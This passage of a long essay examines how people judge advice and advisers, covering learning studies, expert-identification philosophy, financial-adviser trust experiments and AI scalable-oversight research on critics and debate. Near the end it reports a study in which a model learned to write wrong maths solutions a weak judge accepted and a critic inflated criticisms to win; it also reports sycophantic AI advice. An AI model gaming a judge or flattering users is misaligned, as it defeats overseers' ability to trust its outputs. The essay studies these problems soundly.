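Students can also misjudge a single class. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to classes that used active teaching. Both groups got the same material and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. In a plain-language account, *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty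 recommend telling students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. That advice works only where the teaching is known to be good, because students also struggle when a teacher explains things badly.

Other studies have mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. The students were not randomly assigned to their classes, and the comparison covers only what they thought they had learned. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that an active workshop was associated with greater knowledge and confidence but not with better evaluations, though only 39 students completed their questionnaire.

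In a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, which agrees with the usual finding that active teaching works better. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school behind them, and the researchers suggest that advanced students may judge their own learning better. If so, people's immediate ratings become more reliable as they learn more about the subject, much as the better students in Kruger and Dunning's grammar study were better at grading other people's tests. The subject also differed from that of the physics courses, which could explain the contrast just as well.

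### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Expert raters can misjudge ideas too. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, started from research proposals about language models that experts had already scored. People had written some, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen proposal on a topic that researcher had selected. The researchers carried out the proposals and wrote short papers on them, which took an average of 103 hours each. A new group of 58 experts then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

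| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant on all four measures.

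The first scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between an idea's scores before and after was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. On the other measures, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. These figures are imprecise because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. For the AI ideas' effectiveness, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.25 and 0.54.

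The experts' comments suggest that the first scores were so unreliable because several experts assumed, when they read the proposals, that the methods would work. After the experiments, they could see that a method was barely better than a simpler one, or that it cost too much to run. One AI proposal called for tests on a dataset that turned out not to exist.

The later scores are still expert opinions, though based on actual results. If the second group of experts had just been stricter, the human ideas' scores would have fallen too, but on three of the four measures they hardly changed. The AI proposals evidently looked better than they were. Wentworth would expect this from a system trained to please reviewers, but Si and colleagues didn't test whether training was the cause.

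Random assignment also meant that the researchers had to try ideas they might never have chosen, so Si and colleagues learned how unattractive ideas turned out as well. But the man will follow only advice that has already persuaded him. If he rejects the wisest answer because it looks naive, he will never learn from the results that he was wrong.

### Telling an adviser who is right 65% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time

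The results of advice depend partly on luck, so a single result is weak evidence of how good an adviser is, and people need many results to tell which of two similar advisers is better.

Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 65% of the time and another's 60%, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. A researcher wants a test that detects this difference 80% of the time, and that wrongly reports a difference between two equally good advisers only 5% of the time. Statisticians call these figures 80% power and a 5% significance level. The number of cases needed for each adviser is approximately

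n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With 0.65 and 0.60, the part in square brackets is 0.2275 + 0.24 = 0.4675, and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 cases for each adviser. Larger differences take far fewer cases:

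| Success rates | Cases for each adviser | Time needed at one case a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% and 60% | 1,470 | 28 years |
| 70% and 60% | 350 | 7 years |
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 18 months |
| 90% and 60% | 30 | 7 months |

The man doesn't need a test this strict if he only wants to choose an adviser. He could pick whichever one has had more successes so far. But after 20 cases each, the 65% adviser would be ahead only about 56% of the time and behind about 31% of the time, and they would be tied the rest of the time. Choosing the wrong one would lower his chance of success by only five percentage points. Most people never see even 20 comparable results of a friend's or counselor's advice, let alone of advice about family loans.

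A company whose AI system advises millions of people could collect 1,470 cases in a day if it could later find out how they turned out. But having many cases doesn't make them comparable. A debt counselor who accepts desperate clients may give better advice than one who turns them away, yet succeed less often. Adding a thousand more clients of the same kinds would make the two success rates more precise, but comparing them would still be misleading.

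### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the man pays the landlord and his brother keeps his home. To know whether the advice helped, he would have to know what would have happened if he had refused. The landlord might have agreed to wait, or a friend might have paid. Nobody can see both outcomes for the same person, so researchers give advice to a randomly chosen group and compare its average results with those of a group that didn't get it.

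The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial of this kind, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being before and after the conversation, and about 95% answered again two to three weeks later.

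At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose advice was about hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. They were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yaniv's finding that people discount opinions far from their own, because advice can be surprising without contradicting anything the person believed.

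Luettgau and colleagues asked people how much better the advice they received had made them feel. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who didn't, and their well-being improved more. But the same was true in the control group, where people who followed advice about hobbies gave ratings about one point higher. Without the control group, the advice about problems would have looked successful. People who act on advice may already be more motivated to improve their lives, or more willing to tell researchers that something helped.

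The researchers found no lasting benefit when they compared the whole groups. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group. Two to three weeks later, there was no detectable difference. A similar share of each group, about 6 to 8%, had developed more serious symptoms of anxiety or depression.

Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether advice is better than no conversation. Good career advice might take longer than three weeks to help, or might improve someone's career without affecting a general measure of well-being. The trial also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. It used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so it can't settle how newer models' advice affects people.

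A later trial with a different comparison got a more favorable result. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, assigned 254 people who had been through a breakup to either a single session with a chatbot or a survey only. They designed the chatbot to challenge people's painful beliefs about the breakup instead of agreeing with them. After a week, distress had fallen by an average of 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey group. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the survey group.

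After a month, people who had only filled in surveys had improved about three-quarters as much as people in the chatbot group. They had had time to recover, and some may have had help from friends. Someone in the chatbot group who felt much better might well have given the chatbot all the credit, including for improvement that would have happened without it. The remaining difference suggests that the session helped, but not that the chatbot's approach was the reason, since 20 minutes of sympathetic attention might have worked as well. A third of the participants also missed the one-week follow-up.

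*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react to AI advice. In the study, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships every day for five days. The research questions included how close people felt to the model, how much they relied on its suggestions and how much they told it about themselves. Even complete answers would not show whether anyone's relationships had improved.

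### When the advice changes the person who judges it

Years later, the man could say whether he is glad he followed the advice. He would know far more than when he asked, but the advice may also have changed what he cares about.

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned that in any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her deepest preferences or her sense of who she is. Having a child is often both. Paul also imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all become vampires and tell her they love it, but they say she can't understand what it is like while she is still human. She can't predict how much she would value that life, and if she tries it, she will be a vampire when she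 judges whether she chose well. Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by comparing how much they expect to value each outcome, but they can still ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

Family advice can change people more gradually. Suppose one adviser tells the man to stop seeing relatives who owe him money. After a few years without them, he comes to think of family as a burden and is glad he took the advice. Now suppose a different adviser had told him to forgive every debt. He gets used to giving money away and is glad he took that advice too. The two pieces of advice are nearly opposite, but he comes to approve of whichever one he follows, so his approval can't show which was better.

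The odds calculation from the discussion of advice that looks wrong also applies here. If 95% of people would later endorse good advice and 85% would later endorse bad advice, an endorsement multiplies the odds that the advice was good by only 95/85, or about 1.12. A 50% chance rises to about 53%. These percentages are invented, but the two will be close for any advice that makes people approve of it. Regret would be much stronger evidence, because by the same figures people would regret bad advice three times as often as good advice (15% against 5%).

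A changed person can also be a better judge of the advice. The man might once have thought that his brother was avoiding him out of selfishness, and since learned that his brother was ashamed. His new view of the advice would then rest on a fact he hadn't known. But learning something about his brother and only getting used to living with the decision can both feel like growing wiser, so he would have to work out which had happened.

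An experiment with AI models shows how hard it can be to tell whether people's lives or their standards have changed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an AI model every other day for three weeks. The model actively agreed with some people and stayed neutral with others. People with the agreeable model found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral model.

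The difference is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another experiment would have to confirm the result. If the difference is real, the agreeable model may have damaged people's relationships or led them to expect more understanding from their friends than friends usually give. Ibrahim and colleagues favor the second explanation. People with the agreeable model felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this statistically accounted for part of the fall in satisfaction. They did not spend significantly less time with other people, a measure that doesn't depend on their expectations.

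Outcomes like this are the best answer to the problem that following advice can change the values a person uses to judge it. Even if his values have changed, the man can see whether he is in debt, whether his brother has a home and whether the two of them still speak. Before he acts, he could list the outcomes he would count as failures, then check the list a year later. If he borrowed money to pay the rent and now can't repay it, that will probably be a bad result by both his old values and his new ones.

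The list won't settle every case. Suppose he refuses the loan and his brother never speaks to him again. He would at first have called this a disaster. If he now thinks the peace and quiet is worth the broken relationship, he agrees with his earlier self about what happened but disagrees about how much it matters.

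## Judging the adviser instead of the advice

The man may never learn whether paying the landlord was wise, but he might still have good reason to trust the person who suggested it. Few patients can assess a diagnosis, yet many choose their doctors with some care. If the man could tell which adviser has the best judgment, he could follow her advice even when it looks wrong to him. But choosing her also takes judgment, and philosophers since Plato have asked whether people can identify an expert without already having the expert's knowledge.

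### Socrates on doctors and quacks

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Critias defines temperance as knowing what one knows and what one doesn't. Socrates sees the appeal, because people who could recognize knowledge in themselves and in others would leave every task to someone who understood it, and would live "without error". But he argues that temperance, defined this way, can't give them that ability.

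He considers someone who understands what knowledge is but knows no medicine, and who wants to tell a real doctor from a fake. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge by being about health and disease, so the examiner has to check whether what the doctor says about them is true and whether what he does about them is right. Only another doctor knows enough medicine to check either. By the same reasoning, a person would have to be wise already to tell a wise adviser from a fraud.

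Socrates considers the doctor's words and treatments but not what happens to the patients. Someone who doesn't know how to set a broken leg can still see, months later, whether the patient walks. This reply to Socrates works better for medicine than for advice, because people often can't interpret the results of advice even when they can see them.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to decide which of two supposed experts to believe, like a juror hearing two expert witnesses. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. Goldman lists five things that might help:

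1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Whether other experts agree with them.
3. What other experts think of them, including any degrees and licenses.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their records of being right.

The novice usually can't tell whether the claims in an expert's argument are true. But he can notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, and Goldman counts that as some evidence of greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, since a coach can teach someone to give them. The man could show the flat refusal to the wiser adviser, show her advice to the woman who wrote the refusal, and see who has a reply, though he still might not know whether the reply is any good.

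Agreement from other experts is evidence that the first expert is right only if they would be less likely to agree when the first expert is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a partial follower's agreement can be useless as evidence. If someone repeats his grandmother's opinion 80% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.80/0.80, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts accept.

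An adviser's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If the man's sister urges him to pay the rent because their brother would otherwise move in with her, he can take her motive into account without knowing anything about evictions.

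Goldman thinks an expert's record "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". Socrates' argument seems to rule this out, since a novice would have to know the right answers to tell how often the expert had been right. Goldman replies that a novice may be able to check an answer later even if he can't check it now. In 2001, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that she knows something he doesn't, without learning it himself. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the question has many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

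A track record also makes the other kinds of evidence more useful. Once novices have confirmed that a few people are experts, they have reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. But Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record, and a juror can't look one up during a trial. The man would need clear outcomes, and well over a thousand of them for each adviser, to reliably tell two similar advisers apart. A paid rater who sees two unsigned answers has no record to go on, only the arguments in them.

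### Cognitive islands

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, asks what people can do in fields where novices can't interpret an expert's track record. Nguyen calls a domain obvious if it has tests whose results an average adult can understand. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target or whether a car starts after a repair. Some tests cover a whole profession. Nguyen can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says about airplanes, but he trusts licensed engineers because planes rarely crash.

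A domain is subtle if it has no such test. Nguyen, for example, can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can still assess some subtle domains through their connection to an obvious one. Nguyen calls this indirect calibration, a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. People who trust the engineers for that reason also have a reason to trust the physicists and their rankings of one another. According to Goldman, Kitcher used the term more narrowly, for scientists who judge a colleague by the opinions of other colleagues whose views they have already checked against their own.

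A cognitive island is a domain that has no test novices can understand and no connection to another domain that has one. Only experts there can tell who the experts are, as Socrates claimed about medicine. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely islands, though he doesn't argue for morality at length. An immoral person wouldn't recognize a morally good recommendation, and no other field seems to depend on the results of moral thinking as engineering depends on physics. He also thinks isolation is a matter of degree. High finance had tests before the mortgage crash, but they were so obscure that for a time outsiders were nearly as unable to identify experts as they would be on a true cognitive island.

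### Cholbi's credentials problem

Michael Cholbi drew a bleaker conclusion in 2007, which Nguyen describes and rejects. Cholbi accepts that moral experts exist and can recognize one another. He argues that other people can't recognize them, because it takes moral discernment to tell good moral advice from bad, or good reasons for it from bad ones. In his view, experts don't need moral advice, so anyone who does need it can't identify a good source. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem.

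Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice about morality, and that experts ask each other for help all the time. In one of his examples, a friend needs only moments to reach conclusions that would take him a month, so he follows her when he has to decide quickly what to do about a student's plagiarism. In another, he knows he tends to misjudge racial matters, so he defers to a friend who has shown good judgment about everything else. If the man knew he had never been fair to his brother, he could likewise ask a colleague whose judgment about people at work he has come to respect. This assumes that good judgment in one part of morality carries over to another, which Nguyen finds plausible.

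It is harder to explain how the man could tell that an adviser's judgment is better than his own. If he checks her views against his, every disagreement counts against her. Nguyen suggests looking at how two people come to agree. He describes an academic advisor who keeps challenging his considered views with arguments that he usually ends up accepting. Since the better arguments keep coming from the advisor, he has reason to think that the advisor is the better judge. Here a person recognizes someone above his own level, but only after many conversations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone whom a skilled manipulator had repeatedly talked into bad positions could describe the experience in the same way.

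Even simple agreement can lead people to a better judge than themselves, as long as they are right more often than wrong. Suppose a woman is right about 70% of yes-or-no moral questions, an adviser is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

She would agree only half the time with an adviser who is right half the time. If she trusts whichever adviser agrees with her more, she will choose the 90%-accurate one. The table compares her with someone who is right only 30% of the time.

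| Adviser | Agreement with a person who is right 70% of the time | Agreement with a person who is right 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 70% | 30% |
| Right 90% of the time | 66% | 34% |
| Right 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Right 10% of the time | 34% | 66% |
| Repeats the person's own opinions | 100% | 100% |

The person with poor judgment prefers the adviser who is right only 10% of the time, and listening to him will make that judgment worse. Nguyen reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. People with fairly good moral judgment can choose advisers who improve it, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose one who corrupts him further. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. A person can be trapped in one without being lazy or dishonest, because even if he asks for second opinions and checks his views in good faith, he uses the same faulty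 judgment to decide whose opinions count. In an obvious domain, a visible failure such as a plane crash could alert him.

As the last row of the table shows, an adviser who repeats a person's own opinions agrees with her more often than a perfect adviser would. Anyone who chooses advisers by agreement therefore needs a way to exclude flatterers.

People might try to avoid this problem by listening to everyone equally. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner that Nguyen discusses, this helped only if more confident people were also more likely to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

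People on an island also can't agree on a license for experts. Nguyen credits this point to Sarah McGrath, who observed that moral vision has no equivalent of the eye exam. Piran's proposed panel for judging advice would face the same difficulty, because people who disagree about family duty will also disagree about who should sit on the panel.

### Whether practical wisdom is an island

Much of the loan advice depends on abilities that can be tested. The wiser adviser's claim that the man won't get his money back is a forecast, and he could check whether her earlier forecasts came true. If she offers to negotiate with the landlord, he can see what terms she gets. When she says that the brother may be avoiding him because of the old debts, she is trying to read another person. The brother might confirm it one day, and researchers can test how well people read others, as Carter and Weber did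 using job applicants who lied.

A good record in these areas would show that the adviser understands how people behave and knows how far to trust her own opinion, which is part of what Johnson and colleagues mean by intellectual humility. For example, she might have written down 50 predictions about how friends' loans, jobs and marriages would turn out, said she was 80% sure of each, and been right about 40 of them. A bad record might be even more informative. If she often misjudges what people will do, she will recommend the wrong thing however kind her intentions, because her advice depends on what the brother does next.

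But a successful con artist also has to predict, negotiate and read people well. His record would show that he is good at getting what he wants, but not whether he wants the right things. An honest adviser with the same record might still give too little weight to the man's wife.

Nguyen's account of indirect calibration explains why an adviser's track record doesn't settle whether she is wise. Working reactors are evidence for particle physics because they rely on its results and would probably fail if those results were badly wrong. A wise adviser relies on forecasts, but their accuracy doesn't depend on her values, such as what she thinks a man owes his brother. Accurate forecasts therefore can't confirm her judgment of what matters. Practical wisdom is only partly a cognitive island in Nguyen's sense, since novices can test an adviser's understanding of people but may have no independent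 test of her values.

The record could still be indirect evidence about her values if being right is partly a general skill. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a blog post, suggests half-jokingly that people who don't want to study economics could find economists who accepted an early date for the settlement of the Americas when that was still a fringe view, and follow their investment advice. Someone who weighs evidence well in one field might also do so in another. Moral mistakes often start from false beliefs or bad reasoning, so a good forecaster's opinion about the brother may deserve some extra weight. But one correct fringe belief is weak evidence, because people who simply like fringe beliefs will sometimes be right too.

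Novices can also recognize some very bad values, such as those of an adviser who tells the man to deceive his wife. This helps him rule out some advisers but not choose between two decent ones with different priorities.

### Right on easy questions, trusted on hard ones

Financial advice should be easier to judge than advice about a brother, because some financial questions have correct answers. In *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) studied how people come to trust a financial adviser when they can judge only part of what the adviser tells them. *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (2014), an earlier version of the study, describes 1,274 Australians who watched videos of actors playing two advisers who gave opposite recommendations on four topics. Most people found two of the topics easy: paying off credit card debt and combining old retirement accounts.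 Diversifying investments and choosing an index fund by its fees were harder.

On each topic, one adviser was right and the other wrong. Participants chose whose advice they would follow, and each correct choice earned an entry in a prize draw. They chose correctly 83% of the time. Afterwards, they compared the two advisers on trustworthiness, competence and other qualities.

Some participants saw an easy topic first, then the two hard ones, then the other easy one. They rated an adviser who was right on only the two easy topics about as trustworthy, competent and professional as one who was always right. They rated an adviser who was right on only the two hard topics less trustworthy than any other kind except those who were always wrong.

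Participants were partly being sensible. If an adviser is right on questions people can check, that is some evidence about the ones they can't. Many seem to have gone further and treated unclear advice as more evidence for what they already thought. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, tested this on 2,003 people. In their model, λ is the client's belief that an adviser is good, and s is the probability that a good adviser's clear advice is correct. A bad adviser's clear advice is correct with probability 1 − s. After one clearly correct recommendation, the client's belief becomes

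λs / [λs + (1 − λ)(1 − s)]

The researchers set s at 0.75, so each clearly correct recommendation triples the odds that the adviser is good. A rational client ignores advice she can't assess. A biased client counts such advice as correct if she already thinks well of the adviser, and as wrong if she thinks badly of him. The table shows each client's confidence that the adviser is good, starting at 50%.

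| Client and adviser | After the easy topic | After one unclear topic | After two unclear topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational client, adviser right on the easy topic | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Biased client, adviser right on the easy topic | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Biased client, adviser wrong on the easy topic | 25% | 10% | 4% |

The biased client becomes almost certain about both advisers without learning anything new about either. Agnew and colleagues estimated that 63% of participants updated their beliefs this way. They inferred both this and which topics each person found unclear from people's choices, so the percentage depends on their model. The model predicted choices better than one in which everyone was rational, including choices by participants whose data they had set aside. The advisers were strangers in short videos, and people may form opinions of real advisers differently.

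An adviser could exploit this. He would begin with questions the client already understands and tell her what she already believes, such as that she should pay off her credit card. Once she trusted him, he would recommend a fund with high fees, and she would take that advice as further proof that he was good. *First Impressions Matter* calls this an "easily replicated confirmation strategy". The 2014 version cites a study by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80% of consumers said they trusted the adviser they had met, although only 5% had received good advice.

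Credentials might not protect the client. In a preliminary test, people judged which of 11 credentials, some real and some invented, best indicated a good adviser. Australia's leading credential came first, but the next two were invented. In the follow-up experiment, participants followed the adviser with a real credential more often than the one without, by 2.6 percentage points on easy topics and 5 points on hard ones. They seem to have relied more on credentials when they couldn't judge the advice.

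A loan salesman could use the same strategy on the man. He might start by advising the man never to guarantee his brother's debts and to ask for the landlord's letter. Both pieces of advice are sound, and the man half knew them already. The salesman then suggests combining the whole family's debts into one loan secured on the man's house, and the man can't tell whether that is a good idea. The early advice is evidence that the salesman knows his subject, but not that he is honest. If 95% of honest advisers and 95% of dishonest ones would give that advice, hearing it doesn't change the odds that he is honest.

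The man would learn more from hard questions whose answers later become clear, like Goldman's about the eclipse. Before signing, he could ask what happened to earlier customers who missed two payments, then check the answer with some of them. He could also find out what the salesman earns from the loan. If he still can't assess the proposal, it shouldn't raise his opinion of the salesman. These checks wouldn't expose an adviser who used the same strategy on moral questions. The adviser could agree that the man's wife deserves a say, then give bad advice about how much to sacrifice for his brother, and the man might never see a result that showed the advice was wrong.

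## Explanations, critics and debate as aids to the rater

If the man can't assess the salesman's proposal alone, he can ask for help. The salesman could explain it, a skeptical friend could look for flaws in it, or the two could argue while he listens. Any of these might help a rater recognize better advice than she could alone. Even an unreliable helper can be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked through difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant or people alone. But with each kind of help, the rater still has to judge something for herself.

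### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

An explanation helps when it supplies a step that the listener was missing but can follow. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. They looked for ideas in its play that human players don't use, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023 preprint, published in a journal in 2025).

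They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that went with its choice of one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and if another AI program could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each idea. The grandmasters first solved some puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's preferred sequences of moves for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

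| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's solution was to move a bishop to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreat it. The pawn's advance would weaken the defenses around Black's king. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained why it worked. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea, but then solved two of four new ones. The lesson on another idea, accepting a loss of material to gain space, was less successful. One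 player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle.

The study had four players and no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's moves, so the gains could partly come from practice or from easier puzzles. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played, which is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero's results show its strength. Schut and colleagues noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one, so some of them may have seen the idea without trusting it.

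The grandmasters could learn from bare moves because they could work out what each move threatened. A beginner would probably have learned very little from the same moves. A person receiving an explanation must therefore be able to follow each step and tell whether it is true. A rater who has been in debt herself may recognize the shame that the adviser sees in the brother. But she might have found it equally plausible if the adviser had said that he was avoiding the man out of contempt, and she cannot check which is right by working through moves, as a grandmaster could.

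### Critics, and what counts as a flaw in advice

A critic gives the rater less to do, because she only has to check the flaw the critic points out, which is easier than finding it herself. Leike's 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, used the example of a language model that writes a large program. A human reviewer would miss many of the bugs, but if another model identifies which line fails and what input makes it fail, she can check that line.

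Leike described an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries written by an AI, summaries written by people, and summaries in which the human writer had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Participants found more flaws in all three kinds when they could read a language model's criticisms, although Leike called the effect fairly subtle.

Leike also proposed a way to test critics when nobody knows the best answer. Researchers take a real answer, make a second, flawed version, and show each person one of the two. Some people get help from a critic and others don't, and the researchers compare how well the two groups find the flaw. They could do this with the loan advice by deleting the sentence about consulting the wife. An audience member objected that a critic might notice signs of tampering without understanding what was wrong, and Leike agreed this would be hard to rule out.

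The rater still has to judge whether the critic is right, and a critic who wants to win may not be honest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. They then had the same model also play a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic's help, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer.

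The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers, which the researchers had but kept from the judge, gave 77.3%. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so a judge can help train a model that outperforms it, at least in mathematics. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues point out that it also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

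A program has a bug if it fails to do what its author intended, and one confirmed failure proves it. Some flaws in advice are similar, such as a false statement about the earlier loans or a failure to mention the man's wife. Once a critic points one out, the rater can confirm it by rereading the advice and the man's message.

Many other criticisms are true without identifying a mistake. A critic could object that the man won't get his money back if he pays the landlord. That is true, and the wiser adviser told him so. But if he refuses, the brother may lose his home. A drawback counts against advice only if some other choice would avoid it without causing something worse. To confirm a flaw of this kind, the rater has to weigh the choices against each other, which is what she needed help with. Leike similarly said he didn't know whether people have a good way to tell which economic policies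 are good.

### Two advisers argue and the rater decides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise highly capable AI systems by having them debate. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning, which gives it an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question but must be able to tell which system is right on the points in dispute.

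Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. AI debaters had the text and could quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge can question it. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate decisions, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones.

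The judges in that experiment lacked information, and could presumably have answered most of the questions if they had read the stories. Someone rating wise advice may instead lack understanding. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all nine. But when the debaters were more capable than the judge and had no extra text to quote, the judge did little or no better with a debate than by answering alone.

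More recent experiments have tested people who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, for example in the history of supersonic aircraft. The table shows how often people in the three studies were right. For Khan and colleagues, "before" means without any help.

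| Study | Questions | One adviser, before and after | Debate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge couldn't read | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology claims | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

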